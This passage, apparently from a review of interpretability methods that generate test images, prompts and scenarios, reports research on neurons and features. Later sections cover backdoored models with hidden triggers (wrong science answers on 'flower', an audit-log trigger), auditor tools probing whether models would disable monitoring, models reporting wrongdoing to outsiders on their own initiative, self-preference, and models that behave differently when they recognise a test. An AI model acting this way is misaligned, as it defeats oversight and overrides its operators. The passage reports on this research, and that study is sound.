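To avoid being limited to these patches, Taparia and colleagues generate the concept pictures. Their method, RLPO, retrains Stable Diffusion until its pictures get a high TCAV score.

The generator first needs some words to start from. A program cuts the test photographs into patches and asks a visual question-answering model seven questions about each patch, such as "What is the pattern in the image?" and "What is in the background of the image?" The program then removes near-duplicate answers, ranks the rest by how well they match the class and keeps the top 20. For zebras, these seed prompts include "stripes", "running" and "mud".

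A reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards which actions pay off, then picks one seed prompt at a time. Suppose it picks "mud". Stable Diffusion draws ten pictures, which the program divides at random into two groups of five. It computes a TCAV score for each group, say 0.40 and 0.55. Because neither is above 0.7, it adjusts Stable Diffusion to make pictures like those in the second group more likely and pictures like those in the first less likely. The adjustment goes into a small set of added weights, so the original model stays intact. The reward is

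$$r = \xi \max(T_1, T_2),$$

where $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the two scores and $\xi$ is a factor that rises from 0.1 to 1 as training proceeds. With $\xi = 0.1$, the reward here is 0.055. The learner picks another prompt, and the cycle repeats. Once a prompt's better group scores above 0.7, the program stops adjusting the generator for it.

This stopping rule is important because the easiest way to raise the score is to draw the class. In an example from Taparia and colleagues, with the seed prompt "zoo" and the class "tiger", the pictures looked more like animals after ten steps, had more stripes after twenty, and had a tiger's colours after thirty. Eventually they showed tigers. A lower threshold stops the process at a more abstract stage, but there is no way to calculate which threshold gives a particular level of abstraction.

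The seed prompts also matter a great deal. Replacing them with strings of random characters made the search very slow, and it produced mostly random pictures. RLPO starts from words that describe the class photographs and moves outwards, rather than searching everything Stable Diffusion can draw, so it shares some of the limits of the retrieval methods it is meant to replace. The paper includes a theorem that generated concepts cover at least as much of what a network has learned as concepts from people or from retrieval. But the proof assumes that the generator's concepts already include all of the others, which is the point in dispute.

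### Unfamiliar pictures with perfect scores

Taparia and colleagues compared RLPO with three retrieval methods on the classifier GoogLeNet. They measured how much the concept pictures resembled the class photographs by comparing their internal representations in two other networks, CLIP and ResNet-50. A similarity of 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

| Method | TCAV score | Similarity according to CLIP | Similarity according to ResNet-50 |
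|---|---|---|---|
| EAC | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Lens | 1.0 | 0.69 to 0.77 | 0.42 to 0.50 |
| CRAFT | 1.0 | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.44 to 0.57 |
| RLPO | 1.0 | 0.49 to 0.52 | 0.02 to 0.04 |

The generated pictures clearly aren't patches of the class, but their low similarity to the patches isn't valuable in itself, since unrelated pictures would also have it. The result is interesting because these unfamiliar pictures score as highly as the patches, so its significance depends on what the score means.

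The human survey has the same problem. Fifty people each saw ten class images, each next to a retrieved concept and a generated one, and chose which of the two the network might have learned. They could choose both or neither. Lay people chose the retrieved concept 93% of the time and the generated one 8%. Computer science graduates who knew about explainability chose them 90% and 35% of the time. Taparia and colleagues conclude that RLPO finds concepts that people can't think of. But people would also reject the generated images if they were irrelevant, and the survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

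In a smaller study, 19 machine learning engineers chose the concepts that they thought GoogLeNet uses to recognise a zebra. All of them chose "stripes", some chose "mud" and most missed "running". The name "running" is misleading, because the pictures for that concept show trees and match the background of the zebra photographs. After seeing which parts of a photograph each concept matched, 18 of the engineers agreed that the explanation helped them understand the network. Their agreement measures how convincing the explanation was, but doesn't show that it was correct.

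Two other experiments come closer to a practical use. For GoogLeNet's "tiger" class, RLPO gave "orange black and white" a score of 0.66 and "blurry image", which matched the background, a score of 0.62. After the researchers trained the network further on 100 generated tigers, "orange black and white" scored 1.0. They concluded that the network now relied only on the tiger, which could be checked by showing it tigers in unusual places. The other experiment used a classifier of blonde hair with a known gender bias. "Female face" scored higher than "male face", and the pictures for "male face" turned into men with long blonde hair. These results plausibly show what the classifier responds to, but the researchers had added the gender prompts by hand, so somebody had already thought to test for that bias.

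### What a score of 1.0 proves

A TCAV score describes a direction in a layer, and that direction depends on both the concept pictures and the random pictures. If a step towards dots lowers the class score for every photograph, a step the opposite way, towards the random pictures, raises it for every photograph, so the random pictures get a perfect score. Taparia and colleagues found this when they tested GoogLeNet with Kim's original picture sets. At one layer, dots scored 0.00 and the random pictures scored 1.00, which doesn't mean that the network recognises the class by random pictures.

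The TCAV score also depends on the layer. Stripes scored 0.67 at an earlier layer of GoogLeNet and 1.00 at a later one. Late layers can give extreme scores partly because, just before the output, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so its gradient is the same for every photograph. $S(x)$ then always has the same sign, and TCAV can only be 0 or 1. The same should apply to the two transformer classifiers that Taparia and colleagues tested at the output layer.

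The method used to fit the boundary can also change the score. At one layer of ResNet-50, the usual method gave dots an average score of 0.60 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.54, which is consistent with three scores of 1 and two of 0. Logistic regression gave 0.00 every time. Taparia and colleagues chose logistic regression for its stability, but a consistent score isn't necessarily correct.

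In Kim's test, someone who collects pictures of stripes makes a guess before seeing the score, so a high score is some evidence for the guess. RLPO keeps changing its pictures until the score is high, which makes a high score weaker evidence. Each score is also based on only five pictures, and both groups of pictures come from the same prompt and generator, so some of the difference between them is probably chance. RLPO's high scores therefore need a separate test.

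Taparia and colleagues attempted such a test by gradually deleting the parts of the zebra photographs that matched each concept and plotting the effect. The results are hard to interpret because the main text treats a larger area under the curve as a sign of importance, while a caption in the appendix calls a lower area better. Still, if deleting the trees from zebra photographs, or replacing them with buildings, consistently lowered the zebra score, that would be much better evidence that the network uses the trees than any score computed from a direction.

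### Rotating the channels to fit the pictures

TCAV looks for one direction at a time. ProDG, the method of Borycki and colleagues, instead replaces all the channels in a classifier's last feature layer with new ones that are meant to correspond to separate concepts. Suppose that the activations at one place in an image are 3, 4 and 0. ProDG measures how well a channel stands out with

$$\mathrm{purity} = \frac{\text{activation of the channel}}{\text{length of the whole list of activations}},$$

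taken at the place where the channel is most active. The length of the list is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2 + 0^2} = 5$, so the second channel has a purity of $4/5$, or 0.8. The feature seems to be spread over two channels.

A rotation can gather it into one. If the first new axis points in the direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, the same activations become 5, 0 and 0, and the first new channel has a purity of 1. The classifier's final weights have to rotate too. If they were 2, 1 and 0 for some class, the class score was $2 \times 3 + 1 \times 4 = 10$. The rotated weight of the first channel is $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$, and $2 \times 5$ is again 10. In general,

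$$W\Phi = (WU^{T})(U\Phi),$$

where $\Phi$ is the list of activations, $W$ holds the final weights and $U$ is the rotation.

To find a good rotation, ProDG uses FLUX to generate pictures that activate each channel. It does this by adjusting the encoded text of the class name that best matches the channel. It also learns a small random variation that makes the pictures differ. The adjusted prompts for all the channels form the prompt bank.

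Training alternates between adjusting the rotation with the prompts fixed and adjusting the prompts with the rotation fixed. Both steps aim to raise the purity of the pictures. When the prompts are being adjusted, one penalty keeps each prompt close to its class name and another discourages identical pictures. Training continues for 15,000 rounds.

To explain how a new photograph was classified, ProDG multiplies each rotated channel's average activation by its weight for the predicted class and picks the channels with the largest products. It then generates pictures from those channels' prompts and draws a box around the region where each channel dominates. ProDG counts negative activations as zero, even though they also affect the class score after the rotation, so the ranking can miss channels whose negative activations matter.

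As the mathematics guarantees, the rotation left ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet unchanged at 80.8%, whereas it fell to 67.8% with InfoDisent, an earlier prototype method. Borycki and colleagues describe the unchanged accuracy as faithfulness to the original model. This faithfulness is limited, because any rotation, even a random one, preserves the predictions. High purity is also weaker evidence than it looks, since the program adjusts the channels and the pictures to suit each other. In a study of BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues, people found patterns in arbitrary mixtures of neurons as readily as in single ones, so patterns in ProDG's channels should be interpreted with caution. A useful test would be to check whether the channels respond to the same features in real photographs not used for training.

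Borycki and colleagues tested the explanations on people. In one task, participants saw an ImageNet photograph with two explanations, one generated starting from the best-matching class names and the other from random names. They chose the one based on the best-matching names 73% of the time. The paper also lists 57% for EPIC, a method that cuts prototypes from real images, and 59% for InfoDisent, but those methods don't start from class names, so it is unclear which task these figures refer to. Results were lower on bird species, which look much more alike.

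Participants also ranked the three methods by how well they explained a classification. ProDG had the best average rank, 1.85, followed by InfoDisent with 1.95 and EPIC with 2.20. The paper reports that the 0.10 gap between ProDG and InfoDisent is significant but the 0.35 gap between ProDG and EPIC is not, which can't be right. The safest reading is that people found the generated prototypes about as good as real ones.

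Starting from class names limits what ProDG can discover, as it did with LINE, and ProDG's penalty for moving away from the starting name limits it further. The pictures lost coherence without that penalty, so Borycki and colleagues can't simply remove it. They suggest looking for better starting prompts.

### A bee class that produces flowers

Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *DiffExplainer*, gave the search more freedom. In their simplest version, the prompt for the diffusion model contains a single adjustable item, a list of numbers in the place where a word would go. The program changes these numbers by following the gradient back from the classifier. For a neuron with activation $a$, it looks for

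$$t^{*} = \arg\max_{t}\ \mathbb{E}_{z}\bigl[a(G(z, t))\bigr],$$

where $t$ is the prompt, $G$ is the diffusion model and $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over random starting noise $z$. The program draws new noise in every round, so the prompt has to work for many different pictures instead of one lucky one.

Images generated for the "bee" class of the classifier CaffeNet showed flowers with no bee. Those for "flagpole" showed the flag of the United States, and those for "dog sled" showed dogs, snow and trees. The older generator of Nguyen and colleagues kept producing bees for the "bee" class. Pennisi and colleagues argue that a generator with a narrow range hides such associations by always supplying the expected object.

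This is better evidence than a TCAV score, because the classifier received the flowers as an ordinary input and responded as if to a bee. Flowers, at least as the diffusion model draws them, are therefore enough to produce the response. They may not be necessary, since the classifier might also recognise a bee on a white wall. Testing that would require pictures of bees without flowers.

Pennisi and colleagues also tried to detect such features automatically. They generated pictures for the five most important features of each of 90 ImageNet classes and used a segmentation model to look for the class's object in them. The program labelled a feature spurious if the object was missing or took up little of the picture. For animals and other living things, its labels matched existing human labels more than 80% of the time when the human labels for a class were all "core" or all "spurious". For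 classes with a mixture, agreement fell to about 50%. Half of the features in these classes were spurious, so random guessing would have done as well. Pennisi and colleagues blame the human labels, which came from people looking at highlighted photographs. They may be partly right, but an automatic test would be most useful for the mixed classes.

One hundred computer science students rated how well pictures made by two methods matched the highlighted part of a photograph. DiffExplainer's pictures averaged 3.08 out of 5, compared with 2.40 for pictures made by altering real photographs to excite a feature. The search doesn't always succeed, and a bad starting point can lead to unclear pictures. A variant that can only use real words explained "bee" as "a picture of flower cluster", and *DEXTER* later based its method on written prompts.

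### An agent that tests its own guesses

All these methods follow a gradient or a score towards stronger responses. A scientist who suspected that a neuron responded to bow ties might instead try a bow tie on a child and on a dog, then replace it with a plain shirt. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, a system that automates this kind of experiment.

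MAIA consists of GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images, and a set of tools that the model operates by writing short programs. One tool finds the 15 real photographs that most activate the neuron being studied. Others generate pictures from a description, edit existing pictures and return the neuron's activation for any picture. MAIA usually starts with the real photographs, generates a guess about what activates the neuron, then tests the guess on new pictures and revises it until it reaches a final description. To reduce the risk that the guess biases how it interprets the pictures, MAIA can have them described by a second copy of GPT-4V that has no access to the earlier experiments.

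The researchers tested MAIA on 300 neurons from three networks. Pictures generated from its descriptions activated the neurons more than pictures generated from the descriptions of MILAN, a method that only describes top-activating photographs. MAIA's results were often similar to those of human experts with the same tools. The researchers also built 85 artificial neurons with known behaviour, such as one that responds to trains or musical instruments and one that responds to a dog only if there is a leash. Human judges thought MAIA's description was closer to the truth than MILAN's in 73% of comparisons, and closer than the experts' in 53%.

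Rott Shaham and colleagues then tested MAIA with some of its tools removed. It did worse with only real photographs or only generated images than with both. It did better with a stronger image generator. Real photographs seem to be good for suggesting a hypothesis, and generated images for testing it.

The strongest evidence that these tests find something real comes from an attempt to repair a classifier. The classifier had learned four dog breeds from pictures in which each breed usually appeared against one type of background, but the backgrounds were switched in the test pictures. The researchers picked the 50 most informative of the network's 512 final features, and MAIA ran experiments to find which of these responded to a breed whatever the background. The researchers then trained a new final step using only the 22 features MAIA chose.

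| Features kept | Accuracy with switched backgrounds |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 73.1% |
| The 50 most informative | 77.9% |
| 22 of those at random | 70.5% |
| The 22 most informative | 75.7% |
| 23 chosen with MILAN | 78.6% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |
| The 22 most informative, using balanced data | 86.5% |

MAIA never had access to pictures with balanced backgrounds, yet its choice was almost as good as one based on them. Unlike a high score, this result would be hard to explain if MAIA's descriptions were wrong. However, this was only one experiment, with four breeds and synthetic pictures.

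MAIA makes mistakes that a careful person would avoid. It sometimes draws conclusions from very few pictures or looks only for evidence that confirms its hypothesis. Its editing tool may remove the wrong object or none at all. Rott Shaham and colleagues therefore recommend human supervision, and note that a network may be biased even if MAIA finds no bias.

### Do the descriptions hold for ordinary photographs?

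A description can predict a neuron's strongest responses but miss most of its weaker ones. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 for poodles and 5 for all other dogs. Pictures generated from the description "poodles" would activate it strongly, but the description would leave out the other dogs, which appear in most of the photographs that activate the neuron.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used a test that penalises this. They estimated the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept across ImageNet's validation photographs, where 1 is a perfect match. For each description, two people marked whether the concept was present in each of 90 photographs, which the researchers chose to be as informative as possible. The study covered 100 neurons in each of two networks.

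MAIA averaged 0.12. The best method, Linear Explanations, averaged 0.19 and CLIP-Dissect 0.16, though both only choose from fixed lists of concepts and generate no pictures. Oikarinen helped to develop both, but the method of comparison seems fair. The study attributes MAIA's result to its inconsistency and to its focus on the highest activations, which leads to overly specific descriptions. MAIA gave no description on the first attempt for roughly 30 of the 200 neurons. It was also expensive, at about $65 for 100 neurons in one network and $116 in the other.

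All the correlations were low, so none of these descriptions explains most of what a neuron does. MAIA can test hypotheses with new pictures, but that evidently doesn't make up for testing the wrong range of responses. An agent could use the same tools to look for weaker responses. Oikarinen and colleagues also think MAIA might do better on features with a single clear meaning.

### Networks with planted habits

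*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, MAIA's successor, which looks for the features a network relies on to recognise an object. It adds a check after reaching a conclusion. If SAIA concludes that a network recognises teddy bears by their educational setting, another language model writes prompts for teddy bears with and without such a setting. FLUX generates the images, and SAIA compares the network's scores for the two groups. If the scores are too close, SAIA has to explain why and start again. In this example, pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest, so SAIA revised its hypothesis. It usually stopped after two to four rounds.

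Li and colleagues built 130 test models with planted biases, such as a bird detector that gives a lower score when the bird isn't on a beach. They made each model by combining an object detector with a second detector for the planted attribute. They therefore knew the correct answer for each model, although the planted biases are probably more clear-cut than those a network learns in training. When the planted bias was strong, GPT-4 judged SAIA's description closer to the truth than those of MAIA and two other baselines in about 60% of comparisons.

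SAIA found that two widely used networks rely on the setting of a picture. CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists, and a version of YOLOv8 trained for driving relies on pedestrian crossings to detect pedestrians. The networks' scores rose when the feature was present and fell when it was absent, a comparison missing from the example of the bee and its flowers. These tests used generated pictures, so someone responsible for a car that uses the detector would still want to repeat them with photographs of people crossing the road elsewhere.

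Researchers still use agents of this type. *AnyBottle* (2026), which labels the concepts inside image models, gives a MAIA agent 25 rounds with real, generated and edited pictures and asks it to try only one to three prompts or edits at a time.

An agent's guesses still come from a language model, which may not suggest an unusual habit. SAIA did worse on models with planted habits that contradict common associations, such as an apron detector that responds only when a man wears the apron, though it improved with more rounds. Li and colleagues also tested ten models with two planted habits each. Five responded only when both attributes were present, for example a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA identified both in four of them. The other five responded to either attribute, and SAIA found both in only one, probably because it stopped looking once the first had passed its check. MAIA never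 found both attributes.

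## Does the approach work for language models?

Most of the networks discussed so far take pictures as input. Language models take text, which is harder to synthesise because it has no in-between values. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can only change a token by replacing it with another, such as "dog" with "wolf". There are far too many combinations to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 12-token prompts has 57 digits.

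### Swapping tokens

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a program can compute gradients for those numbers. The program could therefore run activation maximisation on the embeddings and then replace each result with the nearest real token. But Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) point out in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that the final prompt may activate the neuron only weakly.

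Their own method uses the gradient only to suggest which tokens to swap. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the current token, $e_j$ the embedding of a possible replacement, and $g$ the gradient of the activation with respect to the embedding at that position. The swap should then change the activation by about

$$\Delta a \approx (e_j - e_i)\cdot g.$$

If embeddings had only two numbers and the gradient were $(2, -1)$, replacing a token with embedding $(0.5, 0.5)$ by one with embedding $(1, 0.2)$ should raise the activation by $0.5 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 1 = 1.3$. One backward pass gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and a swap is a large one, so the program runs the model on a sample of promising swaps and keeps the best. This procedure, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), comes from research on adversarial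 attacks.

On its own, GCG produces gibberish, because nothing in the search favours readable text. Thompson and colleagues therefore add a fluency term, which serves as the prior:

$$L_\lambda(t) = a(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

Here $t$ is a prompt of $n$ tokens, and $p$ is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. The language model can be the network under study, in which case its own probabilities serve as the prior. Perplexity summarises these probabilities in a single number, which is lower for more predictable text. A typical 12-token passage from the Pile, a large text collection, has a perplexity of about 40, and a passage one standard deviation above the average on a logarithmic scale has a perplexity of 121.

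The best value of $\lambda$ differs between neurons, so the algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), tries eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10, and keeps one prompt for each. In each round, it makes 32 variants of every prompt by swapping one token, then picks the best of all 256 for each $\lambda$. The search often gets stuck, so every 30 rounds it discards all but one prompt and continues from there. A full run of 300 rounds takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

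In one experiment, the aim was to make the model predict "dog" as the next token. Thompson and colleagues banned "dog" from the prompts, because otherwise the search often just repeated it. These are three of the results:

| Prompt | Lead of "dog" over the best alternative | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a" | −1.58 | 72 |
| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 3.24 | 208 |
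| "canine reading Bh triv", followed by stray symbols | 4.62 | 18,841 |

The top prompt has the highest total of the three when $\lambda$ is 10, the middle prompt when $\lambda$ is 1, and the bottom prompt when $\lambda$ is 0.1.

### What readable text costs

Keeping prompts readable reduces activation by widely varying amounts. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO once for each of six neurons in Pythia-12B, an open language model. Depending on the run, the best prompt with a perplexity below 100 reached between 6% and 84% of the run's highest activation.

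Requiring fluency can also remove the advantage of synthesised prompts over real text. EPO's unrestricted prompts activated random directions in the model's activations more strongly than the best passages among 100 million tokens of the Pile. But the Pile passages did slightly better than EPO prompts with a perplexity below about 400.

The results were more favourable for a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example". At a perplexity of about 55, EPO's prompts activated it more than any passage in a scan of 500 million tokens did. The prompts also showed that it responds to "ejemplo", to the misspelling "exmaple" and to odd combinations such as "ie example, if". The combinations suggest that the neuron detects several phrases and responds more when more than one is present. That would be hard to learn from a corpus, because people rarely write such combinations.

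However, only activations above 5 reliably indicated an example-related phrase, and many unrelated prompts produced weaker activations. The highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs with different random starts, so a single run can miss what a neuron responds to. EPO's prompts activated another neuron more strongly than the corpus text did, but they had no clear common meaning.

### Features with misleading labels

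*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) presents 715 tasks for methods that edit text to change what happens inside a language model. In 205 of them, the text must activate a chosen feature that a sparse autoencoder found in the model's activations. The researchers chose features that vary in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to a single token or a whole passage.

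They also introduced two versions of EPO that can change several tokens at once. This helps when no single swap improves a prompt, for instance because one word consists of two tokens. EPO-Assist periodically has GPT-4o write new variations of the current prompts. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation, along with some random ones, and has a language diffusion model fill in the rest.

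Each of the three versions of EPO produced text that activated the feature more strongly than the top corpus examples for about 95% to 97% of features. GPT-4o did so for only 17%, although it had seen those examples and a description of each feature. EPO-Inpainting beat the original EPO for 60% of features and lost for 37%. But the test accepted text with a perplexity of up to about 8,100, and much of the text near that limit is unreadable, so the high success rates don't show that fluent text usually activates features more strongly than the top corpus examples.

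Some of the synthesised prompts corrected existing explanations. The top corpus examples for one feature suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but prompts that mentioned famous people from the past activated it more. Another feature responded mostly to the number "1", but its description was misleading. GPT-4o relied on the description and failed to activate the feature.

In 500 other tasks, EPO rewrites one sentence of a story to change the word the model predicts at the end. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the target was "rash" in the sense of "hasty". EPO instead produced a nonsensical sentence containing "shingles" and "fever headache", which made the medical sense of "rash" more likely. These words showed how the model had arrived at its prediction.

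The remaining ten tasks used models with a hidden trigger. One model gave wrong answers to science questions whenever the prompt contained "flower". EPO recovered this password in 5.1% of attempts and never recovered passwords of two or three tokens. Graham and colleagues attribute this to the search earning no reward until the whole password is present. For another trigger, a log entry suggesting that the model was being audited, EPO succeeded only when the search targeted an internal direction that detected the trigger. The researchers had found that direction using known examples of the trigger, which someone searching for an unknown trigger wouldn't have.

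### Training a model to write the text

Two methods from 2026 address EPO's slowness and its tendency to get stuck. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) found that the success of a GCG search depends heavily on its starting prompt. ADAPT therefore builds several groups of prompts by adding likely tokens, then improves them with token swaps, some guided by gradients and others chosen because the language model assigns them high probability. Prompts compete mainly within their own group, which prevents near-copies of one prompt from taking over. On features of the model Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT consistently reached higher activations than GCG and EPO. Each search took about 80 seconds, but running one for every feature still takes a lot of compute, whereas a single corpus scan can cover thousands of features.

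De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, do the expensive work once by training a model to write the text. They call it a Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel, or MAEM. It starts as a copy of the language model under study, Qwen3.6-27B. It receives a direction $v$ in the residual stream, the list of numbers that successive layers of the model update for each token. It then writes a text $x$, and the original model reads that text. The reward is

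$$s(v,x) = \max_t \cos\bigl(v, h_t(x)\bigr),$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the list of activations at token $t$. A cosine of 1 means that the two point in the same direction. MAEM first learns from pairs of directions and matching texts, then practises with this reward.

In one test, the directions came from passages that MAEM had not seen. MAEM's texts matched these directions with an average cosine of 0.80 on the first attempt and 0.87 when the researchers kept the best of 64. The best passages in a corpus of 10 million tokens reached 0.60. MAEM's texts were slightly more predictable to another language model than the original passages were, so the reward did not lead to gibberish here. EPO used 280 times as much processor time per direction as MAEM took to write 64 texts, not counting MAEM's training.

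MAEM also helped to identify steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. An AI judge read eight texts for each vector and chose among ten concepts. It was right 95.8% of the time with MAEM's texts and 61.4% with corpus passages. A model trained to describe directions in words did about as well as MAEM, but its descriptions are harder to verify than MAEM's texts, which anyone can check by running the original model on them.

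The results for sparse-autoencoder features were weaker. In 89% of cases, at least one of eight texts activated the intended feature, but MAEM exceeded the highest activation in the corpus for only 30% of features. An AI explainer also wrote worse descriptions of the features from MAEM's texts than from corpus passages. De Schamphelaere and colleagues found that MAEM's texts are less varied, which may partly explain the worse descriptions.

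MAEM had the same weakness as EPO with arbitrary triggers. De Schamphelaere and colleagues planted triggers in the model by adding small components to it, and gave MAEM the direction that each component used to detect its trigger. When the trigger was a topic such as Norway, 69% of MAEM's texts named it, but none did when the trigger was a three-digit code. The 69% counts only the more favourable of two opposite directions; with both included, it was 35%.

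Other recent methods start with a description and write text to test it, as MAIA does with pictures. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a language model writes varied sentences that a feature should respond to if its description is right. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) also writes matched controls, which matter because a description can be far too broad and still predict every text that activates the feature. For each hypothesis, the agent compares 12 texts that should activate the feature with 12 that should not, then revises the hypothesis where it did worst. If two hypotheses have similar support, the agent concludes that the feature has more than one meaning. *From Input to Output* (2026) combines corpus examples with short test phrases and also changes activations to see how the output responds.

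### Which words in the prompt matter?

Users are more likely to ask why a language model wrote something offensive than what one of its features responds to. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) adapts counterfactual explanations to such questions. A prompt-counterfactual explanation is a set of words or sentences whose removal from the prompt would make some property of the output, such as toxicity, much less likely, whereas Wachter and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a loan application that would alter the decision.

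Goethals and colleagues identify four obstacles to applying the older methods to language models and propose a way around each:

| Obstacle | Solution |
|---|---|
| The output is a whole text, not a single decision | A classifier scores the text for one property |
| Order and grammar matter, unlike in a list of variables such as income and savings | The user chooses suitable units, such as words, sentences or documents |
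| There are many ways to remove or replace a unit | The program replaces it with underscores by default, but the user can choose another method |
| The same prompt gives different outputs on different runs | The program runs each prompt many times and compares a combined score with a threshold |

Their example of the last obstacle is the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". They ran it 100 times with GPT-2, and most of the stories had negative sentiment. When they removed "horrible", the average sentiment became positive, although some stories were still negative. The word therefore explains the negative average but not every negative story.

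Their algorithm first masks each word separately and scores the new outputs. Any word whose removal brings the score below the threshold is an explanation. The algorithm then tries combinations of the remaining words, smallest first, and skips any that contain an explanation it has already found. It stops after five explanations or 60 seconds.

Goethals and colleagues tested two small open models, LLaMA 3.1-8B and OLMo-2-1B, on news headlines that usually led to articles classified as right-leaning. They generated ten articles for each version of a headline and used a threshold of five right-leaning articles. With so few articles, chance alone can produce false explanations. Suppose a headline leads to right-leaning articles 60% of the time and masking any one word has no effect. Each masked version still has a 17% chance of producing four or fewer right-leaning articles, which would wrongly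 make the masked word an explanation. For a ten-word headline, the chance of at least one false explanation is about 84%.

The underscores may cause problems too. Given one headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate, OLMo wrote eight right-leaning articles out of ten. Masking "Trump" reduced the number to zero, and masking "to" reduced it to one. Such a large drop is unlikely to be chance, and "to" has no political meaning, so perhaps any gap in this headline made OLMo write a different kind of text.

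The evidence is stronger when the words are taken together. The researchers took the 20 words that appeared most often in explanations relative to their frequency in the headlines, then found 100 new headlines that contained many of them. OLMo's articles for these headlines were right-leaning 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the words with synonyms lowered the rate to 31.4%. This is good evidence that the wording affected the output, because the synonyms kept the headlines' meaning roughly the same.

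The evidence is weaker for long story prompts, where the units were sentences. Paraphrasing the sentences in the explanations reduced the average negative-sentiment score from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing the same number of random sentences reduced it to 0.31, so most of the reduction didn't depend on which sentences were paraphrased.

### Scenarios written by another model

Several tools have one language model invent situations for another, because masking words can't show how a model would behave in a situation that nobody has written down. One of the best known is Anthropic's *Petri* (2025). A researcher gives an "auditor" model a short instruction, such as to find out whether the target model will disable a system that monitors it. The auditor writes the target's instructions, plays the user, and invents tools and their results. If an approach fails, the auditor can rewind the conversation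 and try another. A third model then scores the transcripts for traits such as deception. Anthropic tested 14 target models, using 111 instructions for the auditor.

Petri can help to explain a behaviour when researchers change one part of a scenario and keep the rest the same. Some models, acting as agents in a fictional company, had reported apparent wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic varied four aspects of the scenario. The models reported wrongdoing more often when they were acting independently and when the company's leaders were involved. Dramatic remarks, such as a warning that a regulator must not find out, had a measurable effect on only two models.

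The most surprising reports came from scenarios with no wrongdoing. In one, a company was releasing clean water into the ocean, and its documents stated that this was safe. Models still sometimes tried to report it, though less often. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the models were playing a role in what looked like a story. But the documents also contained messages about keeping the matter "under wraps", so the models may have been responding to the secrecy, which could look suspicious in a real company too.

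Petri is meant for exploration. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a companion tool that measures how often a known behaviour occurs. One agent interprets a researcher's description of the behaviour, another invents scenarios that might bring it out, and others carry out the conversations and score them. To test the tool, Gupta and colleagues used instructions to give models ten unusual habits. Bloom distinguished these models from ordinary ones for every habit except self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. The best judge model's scores correlated at 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts.

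Bloom's transcripts can suggest why a rate changes. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured itself less when it had more room to reason. It increasingly pointed out the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own entry, rather than choosing the other options more evenly.

The measured rates also depend on which model runs the scenarios. When GPT-5 ran them, a model with a planted habit of growing more cheerful during a conversation scored only about one point higher than the ordinary model on a ten-point scale. With other models running them, the difference was about six points. A low score can therefore mean that the scenarios were unsuitable. Bloom also can't guarantee that two scenarios differ by exactly one word, so it is less suitable than masking for isolating a small cause.

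People still supply most of the ideas for scenarios. Anthropic found that current models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios but good at varying existing ones. In a 2026 study of harmful actions by AI agents, its researchers invented the scenarios themselves and used Petri to run them.

### Models that recognise a test

An invented scenario shows how a model normally behaves only if the model would behave the same way in real use. This is doubtful when the model's reasoning mentions that it is probably being tested. Petri's early scenarios contained many clues that they were tests. Some messages were dated before the target's training data ended. The auditor's messages also used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users' messages did, and asked almost six times as many questions.

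Gupta and colleagues found that four of 16 models repeatedly showed awareness of being tested. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of self-preference rose slightly when they removed conversations that were unrealistic, invalid or recognised by the model as tests. This is consistent with models behaving better when they recognise a test, but removing the unrealistic and invalid conversations could also have raised the rate.

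Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two ways to reduce models' awareness that they are being tested. A classifier checks each of the auditor's messages and triggers a rewrite of any that seem implausible, and researchers rewrote the scenario instructions with more concrete detail. Together, these changes reduced stated awareness of testing in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Unstated awareness is harder to measure, and Anthropic had no firm evidence of how much it changed.

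Some clues that a scenario is a test are hard to remove because the test depends on them. To find out whether a model would misuse confidential files, the auditor has to give it access to some, which may look suspicious. If the auditor makes the opportunity less obvious, the model may miss it. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative in the more realistic scenarios, and the transcripts suggested that some had missed the opportunity because it appeared later and among routine material. Realistic scenarios can therefore be worse at producing the behaviour that researchers want to study, just as readable prompts can activate a neuron less.

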